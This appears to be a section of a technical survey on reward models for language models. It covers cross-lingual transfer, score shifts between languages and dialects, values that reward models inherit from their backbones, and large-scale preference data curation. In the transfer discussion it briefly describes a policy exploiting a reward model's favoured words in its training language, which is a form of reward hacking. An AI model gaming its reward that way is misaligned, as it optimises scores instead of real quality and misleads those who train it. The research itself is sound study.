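DeepSeek made its 14B model by further training Qwen2.5 14B, so the first two backbones share their pretraining. They began 36 points apart on INCLUDE and ended 3 apart. The DeepSeek model's first score is below chance for four-option questions, so it probably had trouble with the format as well as the facts. Qwen3, which Alibaba pretrained on more text in many more languages, finished 7 to 10 points ahead of both. On M-RewardBench, which needs less local knowledge, all three finished within four points of one another.

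The models seem to have learned how to judge from reward training, while most of their knowledge of other countries came from their backbones. Likewise, training the smaller Qwen3 models on the 72-language data raised their INCLUDE scores by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, whereas going from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the score before this training by 8. Qwen3 also had different post-training from Qwen2.5, so comparing them still doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

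### Scores that shift with the language

Reward models also give the same content different scores in different languages, a problem that accuracy on pairs does not show. Zhou and colleagues gave four reward models and four prompted judges identical prompts and responses in 23 languages. Scores were higher in languages that the models know less well. Among the reward models, a language's average score had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its share of Common Crawl. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic had some of the highest scores, and English had the lowest.

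Skywork's 8B reward model, built on Llama 3.1, correctly ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs on safety prompts. But when Zhou and colleagues accepted every response above a fixed score, 23% of the English responses passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. On a prompt about why free speech leads to hate speech, the model in both languages gave a higher score to a response that challenged the premise than to one that accepted it. However, the response that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English, too low to pass, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, high enough to pass.

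The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the gap between two scores. If a reward model adds a constant to every score in one language, training on pairs where both responses are in the same language never corrects it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted judges' scores also shifted, by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that reward models give higher scores when they are uncertain. Languages whose text the backbones predicted less well received higher scores. Within a single language, however, less predictable chat answers tended to receive lower scores, and language still helped predict the score after the researchers controlled for uncertainty. Translation may also affect the scores. Zhou and colleagues describe the test items as professional human translations, but Gureja and colleagues produced them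 with Google Translate.

The shift does not affect best-of-N when all the candidates are in one language, but it matters when developers apply one threshold to every language, as they might in a safety filter. Correcting each language's scores by a constant reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 61% on average. This correction relies on identifying the language, so it can fail on text that mixes languages. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English prompt, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share of responses accepted under the English threshold rose from 50% to 75%.

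### Transfer from English preferences

Reward models trained only on English preferences often work in other languages. We would expect this if a multilingual backbone gives similar hidden states to sentences that mean the same thing, because a direction that separates good answers from bad ones in English should then mostly do so in Spanish too.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested whether a reward model trained on ratings in one language can be used in another. They worked with summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For each language, they trained a reward model on human ratings, using a multilingual backbone with 3.7 billion parameters, and used it to choose summaries or train a policy in the other five. With best-of-N, a larger language model rated the chosen summary above the policy's ordinary output 58.8% of the time,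 averaged over the 30 pairs of training and target languages. When they instead translated the ratings data and trained a reward model for each target language, the figure was 57.5%. When people judged the summaries, the win rate was above 70% in some comparisons.

In several cases, a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to favour particular words in its training language, and that only a policy writing in that language can exploit this. Their evidence is thin, since a simple model based on word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when reward models scored text in their own language and 63% when they scored text in another.

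English was most often the best source language, perhaps because its annotators were more numerous or more careful. Wu and colleagues also tried, without success, to use features of the languages to predict which would transfer well to which others.

How well English preferences transfer depends on the backbone. The next table, based on Hong and colleagues' results, shows how many more points the reward model trained on English pairs scored than the one trained on pairs in the test language.

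| Backbone | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +4.3 | +6.0 | +4.3 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +2.6 | +3.2 | +4.3 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.6 | +1.1 |

Hong and colleagues call English the lingua franca of reward modelling, but the advantage of training on English nearly disappears with the 7B backbone. They explain the advantage by showing that training on English pairs changed the backbone's hidden states least. Training on Korean pairs changed them most and made the hidden states for the same passage in five languages more similar. However, all the non-English pairs were machine translations, and noisy training data might have the same effect.

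The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On Chinese chat, the Llama reward model trained on English was right only 54.7% of the time, against 68.7% for the one trained on Chinese. On Chinese reasoning, the English-trained model scored 79.3% and the Chinese-trained model 52.6%. Yet the Chinese-trained model scored 86.6% on the English versions of the reasoning items, so it had learned to judge reasoning. Translation may have garbled some of the code and mathematics in the training pairs or the test, or left cues that pointed to the wrong answer.

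Transfer looks weaker on noisier preferences. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) used posts from three Reddit forums, translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Reward models trained on the English versions picked the preferred answer between 57% and 68% of the time. Reddit votes are hard to predict in any language, so these low figures don't necessarily mean transfer failed.

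#### Adding other languages to the training data

More recent work suggests that multilingual training data helps even with a strong backbone. Anugraha and colleagues compared mR3 with R3, an earlier set of models trained only on English examples. Both use Qwen3 8B in this table.

| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 88.8 | 86.6 | 82.0 |
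| R3, 14,000 English examples | 88.8 | 85.9 | 80.0 |
| mR3, 100,000 examples in 72 languages | 90.5 | 88.4 | 84.8 |

English-only training made Qwen3 slightly worse at judging other languages, while multilingual training improved it on all three tests. However, the two training sets also differ in size and source, and mR3's gain in English shows that some of the benefit did not come from covering more languages.

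Anugraha and colleagues' data selection also favours languages that existing models handle well. They used GPT-OSS-120B to write the example judgements and kept an item only if the model reached the right verdict under three conditions, one of which required it to reason in the item's language. They then discarded items that a smaller model always got right. The first step would have removed many items in languages that GPT-OSS-120B handles poorly, which are the languages where a reward model most needs examples.

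### The language of reasoning

A generative reward model can read an answer in Swahili and reason about it in English. Anugraha and colleagues trained versions of mR3 that reasoned in English and versions that reasoned in the language of the text. English reasoning was more accurate, and it made little difference whether the instructions and marking criteria were also in English. Training improved reasoning in the language of the text the most, making it more accurate than the original Qwen3 models were when reasoning in English.

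Besides an accurate verdict, users may want to read the reasons for it. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the models' reasoning from 1 to 3. For factual correctness in the raters' own languages, mR3 averaged 2.78 and the untrained Qwen3 model averaged 2.06. Several raters preferred reasoning in their own language to reasoning in English.

English reasoning also has an advantage when no reward model is involved. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train nine language models on puzzles and mathematics in 11 languages, with a program that checked the final answers. A correct answer earned one point, plus half a point if it was in the right format and half a point if the reasoning was in a chosen language. That language was English in the "English" condition and the language of the prompt in the "native" condition. These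 labels do not refer to the language of any preference data.

An answer checker is equally accurate in every language, so differences between the two conditions must come from the models being trained. On languages seen in training, models rewarded for reasoning in English scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, and the advantage was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or German. Better reward models might therefore narrow the gap between languages without closing it.

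Models given a bonus for reasoning in the prompt's language did so in 95% of their attempts. But Dobler and colleagues could use this bonus only where a model already reasoned in that language at least 2.5% of the time, because training can't reinforce something a model never does.

### What translated tests leave out

A benchmark translated from English can contain only distinctions that exist in English. Suppose a customer writes to a German insurance company in formal German, and a chatbot has two possible replies:

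- Können Sie mir bitte Ihre Kundennummer nennen?
- Kannst du mir bitte deine Kundennummer nennen?

The first response uses the formal word for "you" and suits the situation. The second uses the informal one, which many customers would find too familiar. Both translate into English as "Can you please tell me your customer number?" The translations are identical, so no reward model can score one above the other.

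A benchmark translated from English, such as M-RewardBench, can't include this pair because the English original doesn't mark the difference. M-RewardBench therefore can't show that a reward model fails on formality, whether because its backbone might not represent it, its head might ignore it, or response length might outweigh it. The same is true of honorifics in Korean and Japanese.

Other differences between chosen and rejected responses disappear in translation. One RewardBench prompt asks for two words that rhyme with "moon". The chosen response is "Soon, Loon" and the rejected one is "Clone, June, Nore, Tune". In Spanish, "moon" becomes "luna", "soon" becomes "pronto" and "loon" becomes "colimbo", so the chosen response is wrong too. Gureja and colleagues sensibly removed such items but didn't replace them with Spanish rhymes. The translated benchmark therefore tests little wordplay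 or idiom in any language.

Labels also carry norms from one culture to another. Most disagreements between native speakers and the original labels involved safety prompts, where the speakers preferred a helpful but risky answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these as annotation mistakes and settled them with the speakers. That is a reasonable way to check a translation, but it would hide any real difference in what people in Indonesia or Spain consider acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences.

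Tests written for one language or culture can fill some of this gap. INCLUDE covers regional knowledge, though knowing a custom is different from preferring answers that respect it. *CRISP* trains reward models to judge cultural propriety directly. Anugraha and colleagues used IndoPref, a set of preferences collected in Indonesian. The best model, mR3 14B, scored 74.1 on it, compared with 89.2 on M-RewardBench. M-Prometheus 14B scored 48.2, no better than guessing, but its smaller version scored 60.1. People often disagree about which of two answers they prefer, so lower scores are expected on such a test, and weak Indonesian can't explain all of the difference.

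### African American English

Dialects raise the same questions within English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They converted the 1,843 RewardBench items that don't involve code into the dialect, using rules that its speakers had checked.

All 17 models were less accurate on the converted items, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In the original version, one model scored a refusal above a response that gave out a PIN, but it reversed that ranking in the converted version.

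In earlier tests, speakers rated the rules' output about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore partly be reacting to odd sentences, so Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 texts people had written in the dialect, mostly tweets, paired with human rewrites in standard English. On the converted text, every model gave higher scores to standard English. On the human-written texts, six models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. This second test has a weakness too, because reward models don't normally score tweets without a prompt.

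Yang found similarly unstable preferences in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem written in standard English and in African American English. On average, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems. In Ai2's reward models, the preference reversed when the backbone was an instruction-tuned Llama 8B instead of the pretrained one. However, these comparisons are between different prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain score differences between prompts, whether they differ in dialect or language, so the results don't show that a reward model would choose the wrong answer.

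Some evidence suggests that the difficulty begins in the backbone. Yang compared the next-token loss of nine purely pretrained models on both versions of the problems and found that it averaged 0.56 higher per token on African American English. The correct next token therefore had about 57% of the probability that it had in standard English (e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57). Mire and colleagues also found little African American English in common preference datasets. Neither study trained models with more of the dialect, so it is still unknown how much each shortage contributes.

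Mire and colleagues also tested prompts written in African American English. All 17 reward models gave higher scores to replies in standard English than to the same replies in the dialect. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer in standard English even when the user writes in the dialect. Some users may prefer that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. Labels copied from a standard English benchmark can't show which kind of reply these users would choose.

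## Values that reward models take from their backbones

Many questions have several good answers and no correct one. If someone asks whether to take a job far from home, one sensible reply might stress independence and another might stress family. A reward model gives the two replies different scores, and a policy trained on those scores will produce more of whichever kind scores higher. Preference data may contain few comparisons of this sort, so which reply scores higher could depend heavily on the backbone. Most of the evidence for this comes from how reward models score single words.

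### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Researchers can normally test a reward model on only a tiny sample of possible responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested every possible response by limiting responses to one token. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's open Gemma 2 models. Sorting the scores shows which one-token answers score highest and lowest. The researchers call this method exhaustive token search.

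They applied it to ten public reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. Two of these came from one developer, who had trained both on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of code.

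Some biases in the scores may come from the preference data rather than the backbone. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, and the researchers suspect this is because such words often appear in rejected responses.

Word frequency is more direct evidence of pretraining's influence. Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones, although being common doesn't make a word a better answer. After controlling for how positive each word is, the researchers still found a significant link between frequency and score in eight of the ten models when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, in five when it asked for the greatest, and in two when it asked for the best. They suggest that the backbone's token probabilities affect the reward model's scores.

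The 2025 study found mixed evidence on how much the backbone matters overall. On its own, a shared base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. When the researchers added closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard to the regression, the coefficient for a shared base model was only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for leaderboard closeness. But this sample can't separate the two factors well, because models with the same base tended to rank near each other. Three of the four Gemma models were in the top five, and all six Llama models were between tenth and twentieth place.

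### Agency and communion

In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues replaced impressions of the top words with word lists from psychology. The lists cover agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The published dictionary contains word stems, which the researchers completed by hand because automatic completion turned "win" into "winter" and "wing". This gave them 963 words, and they used the 162 nouns among them for their main test.

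They also expanded the prompts. Combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word gives 27 positive prompts. Another 27 ask for the worst thing instead, as a control. A reward model that simply gives high scores to agency words would rank them highly as answers to both questions, whereas one that favours agency as a value should rank them higher as the greatest thing and lower as the worst.

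The researchers tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. For each model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words in each category. On positive prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. On negative prompts, both differences reversed, as expected if the models differ in values.

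The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ranks in both families followed bell curves with the same spread, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random result from the family with the higher average would be higher than a random result from the other about 61% of the time. The two families therefore overlap a great deal.

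The ten highest-scoring tokens follow the same pattern. On average, the Gemma models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, so they show "a preference for agency" only in comparison with Gemma.

The researchers ran the same test with a dictionary of five moral concerns, but the evidence for a difference in values is weaker. On positive prompts, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care words reversed on the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity words went in the same direction whether the prompt asked for the greatest thing or the worst, so they may reflect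 a model's tendency to rank certain words higher as answers to any question.

Model size could also contribute, because three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion weights and none of the Llama models has more than eight billion. To rule out size and other differences between public models as explanations, the researchers examined the backbones themselves and then trained their own reward models.

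### Tracing the difference to token probabilities

If the tilt comes from the backbones, it should be visible before reward training. Christian and colleagues gave the same 54 prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and recorded the probability each model assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns, all single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency nouns higher on positive prompts, Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed on negative prompts. Both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions showed this pattern, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

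The researchers then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. They applied the formula behind POLAR in reverse, asking what reward would turn one existing model, π₁, into another, π₂:

r₁→₂(x, y) = β ln( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + c(x)

Here β is a positive constant and c(x) depends only on the prompt, so neither affects the ranking of responses. The formula describes the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama through training, although Llama was not actually made that way.

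This implicit reward has a practical flaw, because it can be largest for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Gemma gives a junk token a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁸. The logarithm of the ratio is 9.2. For a sensible word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, it is only 1.1. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

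MWLR = ½ (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

where p is the token's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. The sensible word now scores 0.44 and the junk token about 0.00000005.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". They then compared the copy with the original on prompts not used in the fine-tuning, and the ten words ranked highest.

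In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39. The lowest-scoring token was the pair of asterisks that marks bold text, at −0.51, and the second highest was "That". The measure therefore picks up habits of formatting and phrasing as well as values, but it is still striking that two value words ranked so close to the extremes among more than 85,000 shared tokens.

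"Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion weights and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The gap generally grew with model size. The weighting could explain part of this growth, because a model that concentrates more probability on its most likely answer produces larger scores even if its ranking of the words stays the same.

These 21 comparisons used instruction-tuned models and a single prompt. The evidence about purely pretrained models comes from one model in each family. It also concerns word probabilities, and Razin and colleagues showed that a reward computed from a model's probabilities can behave quite differently from a scalar head on the same backbone. Testing whether the tilt reaches the scalar head requires training reward models.

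### Training on identical preferences

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings. They used the Bradley-Terry loss, low-rank adaptation with a rank of 32, and two passes over the data. They trained one reward model from each on about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs. They trained others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection of about 850,000.

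The researchers saved each model every 1,000 steps during training on the Skywork pairs and ran the exhaustive search on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and then stayed roughly constant, with the Llama model still ranking agency words higher and the Gemma model communion words.

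The two models moved closer together on the words whose scores changed most. The Gemma model raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its scores for "accuracy" and "decision".

The final gap depended on the amount of preference data, but little on its source. The researchers estimate that it takes about 100,000 preference pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. This suggests that ordinary preference training can largely remove the difference, at least for these two backbones and this one dimension of value.

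Results from reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct suggest a more persistent effect. These models favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma models did. With the Skywork pairs, the Qwen model's preference for communion did not shrink during training and may have grown. After training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, the Qwen model still differed clearly from both the Llama and the Gemma models. The researchers did not train on the other 740,000 or so pairs in the collection, so the experiment can't show whether more of the same data would have closed the gap.

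The second comes from public reward models that another group had trained on 632,000 pairs and then on Skywork's data. Versions built on Llama and Gemma still differed strikingly in how they ranked agency and communion words. But these models come from *Regularizing Hidden States*, whose training method discourages changes to the backbone's hidden states, so the result is better evidence about the method than about how far 632,000 pairs can shift a backbone's values. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effects of the method and the data would take further experiments.

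Low-rank adaptation also limits how much training can change a backbone, so reward models trained by updating all their weights might lose the tilt sooner. Each point in the comparison seems to come from a single training run, so it is hard to know how precise the figure of 100,000 is.

A likely reason these values persist is that general preference data rarely contains comparisons between them. Few annotators will have compared an answer that praises freedom with an equally good one that praises love. Training on hundreds of thousands of pairs about recipes, essays and code could improve a reward model in most respects while barely changing how it ranks those two words.

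### From one word to a full answer

A one-word response gives the reward model almost nothing to score except the value the word expresses. Real answers also vary in accuracy, length, tone and relevance, and any of these could easily affect the score more than a mild preference for freedom.

Results on dialects give some reason for caution about single-word scores. Yang used a version of the "greatest thing ever" prompt to score tokens that appear only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and tokens that appear only in their standard English counterparts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average across ten reward models. On complete reasoning problems, however, the models' preference between dialect and standard English varied with the task. The two tests are not quite parallel, since the first changes the response and the second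 changes the prompt, and some tokens, such as "Calculate", are implausible answers to the question. Even so, the single-word scores were a poor guide to how the models treated whole texts.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, provide a test with full responses. They asked whether reward models give higher scores to text that a particular language model finds especially likely. For each response y to a prompt x, they calculated

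Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(x, y) − median of s_k(x, y) over the other language models k

where s_m is the log probability that language model m assigns to the response, divided by its length in bytes so that different tokenizers don't distort the comparison. A positive Δs_m means that the response is more typical of model m than of the others. The researchers then correlated this quantity with the reward for 4,800 responses to real user prompts, using ten language models.

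If a backbone's token probabilities carried over strongly to the scores, reward models built on Llama and Qwen should each favour text typical of their own backbone. The table gives the rank correlations for three reward models. The two from Skywork were trained with the same procedure on different backbones, and the one from Ai2 has the same backbone as the first Skywork model.

| Text typical of | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, Qwen3 8B | Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B |
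|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.01 |

The two Skywork models have nearly the same preferences among Llama and Qwen text, and neither clearly favours its own backbone. Across all ten language models, their correlations differ by about 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.09 for the two reward models built on Llama 3.1. On this measure, the training procedure and preference data seem to matter more than the backbone. All the correlations are weak. Squaring the largest one in the table gives about 0.07, so typicality accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in reward rankings.

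This makes it less likely that a backbone's word probabilities pass directly into the scores of ordinary responses, but it doesn't contradict the results on agency and communion. How typical a text is of some model has more to do with style than with values, and two reward models could agree on style while disagreeing about freedom. Skywork also used 26 million preference pairs for these models, far more than Christian and colleagues used for theirs.

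Christian and colleagues discuss the limits of one-word answers. They argue that exhaustive search finds the true best and worst responses of a given length without the arbitrary choices of sampling, and that the results were consistent across 54 prompts. They also point to their 2025 study, which used an optimisation method borrowed from jailbreaking research to find high-scoring answers of two tokens, nine tokens and other lengths. These answers showed the same general patterns as the single tokens, which the researchers call preliminary evidence that the findings extend to longer text. This evidence is quite thin, because a string that an algorithm assembled to maximise a score may look nothing like a normal reply.

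A better test would use pairs of complete answers to questions like the one about the distant job. The two answers in each pair would be equally long, accurate and well written, but one would appeal to independence and the other to family. Researchers could run this test without training new reward models, since Christian and colleagues have published the ones from their training experiments.

### Trade-offs in trained policies

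Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar persistence in policies, using more natural material. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* examines how language models balance honesty against kindness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model is given the expert's rating out of five stars and chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as "not amazing".

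The researchers interpreted the choices with a mathematical model that psychologists had developed for polite speech in people. It assumes that a speaker with opinion s picks the remark u according to its total utility:

U(u; s) = ω_inf · U_inf(u; s) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u; φ)

U_inf is high when the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion, and U_soc is high when the remark makes the listener feel good. U_pre is high when the remark makes the speaker appear to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness. That balance is φ, which ranges from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure honesty). The three weights ω describe how much each goal matters. The researchers estimated φ and the weights from each language model's choices.

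The experiment covered eight combinations of two backbones (Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), two preference sets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF), and two training methods (DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model). Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, pushed both backbones towards informativeness, while HH-RLHF pushed them towards kindness. But Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did under both preference sets and both methods, and this difference persisted through training.

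This resembles the training curves for agency and communion, with rapid early change and a lasting gap between families. However, one result suggests that the reward model can sometimes override the backbone. All four reinforcement learning runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, and ended with φ near 0.7. With DPO, which uses no separate reward model, Qwen's φ rose almost to 1 while Llama's stayed more balanced.

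Murthy and colleagues measured the values of policies, so their study doesn't show what any reward model favours. They attribute the lasting differences to the choice of base model and pretraining data, but they started with instruction-tuned models and did not vary the pretraining data.

### From the backbone to the text

Christian and colleagues have good evidence that the tilt exists in pretrained models, but that evidence doesn't establish that the vast quantity of pretraining data causes it, as they claim. The text is a plausible cause, since a model trained on more praise of freedom should assign a higher probability to "freedom" as an answer. But Gemma and Llama, like the models in any comparison of backbones, also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training method. Google trained Gemma 2 2B to match the predictions of a larger model, and Meta did something similar for Llama 3.2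 3B, so each may have picked up part of its tilt that way.

The same difference appears across model sizes and minor versions, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, models in one family share most of their design and much of their training text, so consistency within a family doesn't show which shared element causes the difference. Neither company has released its corpus, so outsiders can't count how often the texts praise freedom or love.

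Open corpora allow a more direct comparison. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political stances in several training corpora with those of language models trained on them and found an average correlation of 0.88 across policy issues. For the Olmo 3 models, the correlation was already 0.91 after pretraining and rose only to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. The paper cautions that these correlations don't establish causation. The corpora's stances also correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's views would match almost any of the corpora, whether or not it had trained on that one.

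Reward models can also show a political bias after training on non-political data. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) trained reward models on datasets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they contained. In 11 of 12 cases, the models gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. The backbone is a likely source of this bias, since the preference pairs did not cover politics. But the pairs could have taught the models to favour a writing style that happened to be more common in the left-leaning statements, and the study did not establish the source.

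The strongest causal evidence that text can instil lasting values comes from language models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how the pretraining data discussed AI, then gave all four versions of the model identical post-training. The post-training included 2.15 million example conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs, 26,000 of them about safety. Models pretrained with positive discussion of AI still behaved better than the baseline afterwards. The effect survived training on more preference pairs than Christian and colleagues used in any of their runs. The study did not build reward models from these backbones, so we don't know whether their scores would differ too.

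A version of the drug-dose experiment could test this for values, but no one seems to have published one. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trains language models on synthetic documents written to instil particular beliefs about values. Researchers could use the same technique to train one copy of a backbone on documents that favour independence and another copy on equally long and well-written documents that favour close relationships. They would then train both copies as reward models on the same preference pairs.

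Researchers could compare the two on the 54 prompts to see whether a change of text alone can produce a gap like the one between Llama and Gemma. They could also compare them on full answers about real decisions to see whether that gap affects the kind of response people ask for. Repeating the reward training with 13,000 and 106,000 pairs would show whether a tilt known to come from text fades at the same rate.

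## How far more preference data and reasoning can make up for the backbone

Most of the reward models compared so far learned from a few hundred thousand preference pairs at most, and many scored each answer in a single pass. Differences between backbones might look large only because of these limits. A backbone may hold information about accuracy or instruction following that the scalar head never learns to use from a small, noisy preference set. A judge may also encode a fact but be unable to apply it without first writing out some reasoning. If so, developers would do better to spend money on preference data and computation than on choosing pretraining text.

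### Curating 26 million pairs

The strongest evidence for this view comes from the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models, and over 95% are in English. Training on an extra 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement, so the team built a two-stage process to select and correct the pairs.

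In the first stage, fewer than 20 annotators checked labels by hand. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. Language models then labelled further pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and searched for more pairs like those it found difficult. If the reward model gave the labelled outcome a probability of p, the number of similar pairs to retrieve was

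k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8(1 − p) rounded up

Each pair that the model ranked wrongly led to eight new pairs, and each pair that it ranked correctly with a probability of 0.9 led to one. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

The second stage filtered the rest automatically. The team trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset if its label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges. The final set had 26 million pairs.

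Human checking helped most when the annotators could look things up. In a trial of the first round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. With search engines, language models and written guidelines, they raised it to 74.2. Good labels can evidently carry outside information, some of which the backbone may lack.

### The same pairs on different backbones

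The developers trained all their main models on the same 26 million pairs with the same final settings, so the remaining differences should come from the backbones. The table gives RewardBench 2 scores. Its first row is an older Skywork model trained on about 80,000 pairs.

| Backbone | Factuality | Instruction following | Math | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, older pairs | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
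| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.8 | 49.1 | 77.0 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.3 | 46.2 | 73.2 | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.9 | 45.6 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8 | 45.0 | 72.7 | 48.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.2 | 40.0 | 71.6 | 34.0 | 61.3 |

In the first two rows, which share a backbone, the new preference pairs added about 15 points in both factuality and mathematics and 24 in instruction following. The resulting 8B model scored 84.6 on factuality, compared with 74.1 for the best earlier open reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B. The older preference data therefore caused much of what had looked like a limit of the 8B backbone.

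The new data also seems to have closed the mathematics gap between the larger Llama and Qwen models. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, which used at most 350,000 pairs, Qwen2.5 7B led Llama 3.1 8B by 9.9 points. With the new data, Llama 3.1 8B is level with Qwen3 8B, a model from a newer Qwen generation. The gap remains in smaller models, where Qwen3 0.6B leads Llama 3.2 1B by 12 points and does at least as well as Llama 3.2 3B, which has about five times as many weights.

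In instruction following, Llama 3.1 8B leads Qwen3 8B by 17 points, or about 27 of the 160 prompts, which is too many to put down to chance. But the two smaller Llama models score 45.6, about the same as Qwen models of similar size, so the lead is specific to Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen's pretraining text probably doesn't explain it.

One possible reason is that the pairs suited that model best. The first stage selected pairs that were difficult for its current reward model. The paper doesn't name the backbone of the reward model used for selection, but its published training curve is for Llama 3.1 8B. If selection used the same backbone, the dataset would target that backbone's particular weaknesses. The final settings, including a single learning rate for every size, might also have suited Llama 3.1 8B better than the others.

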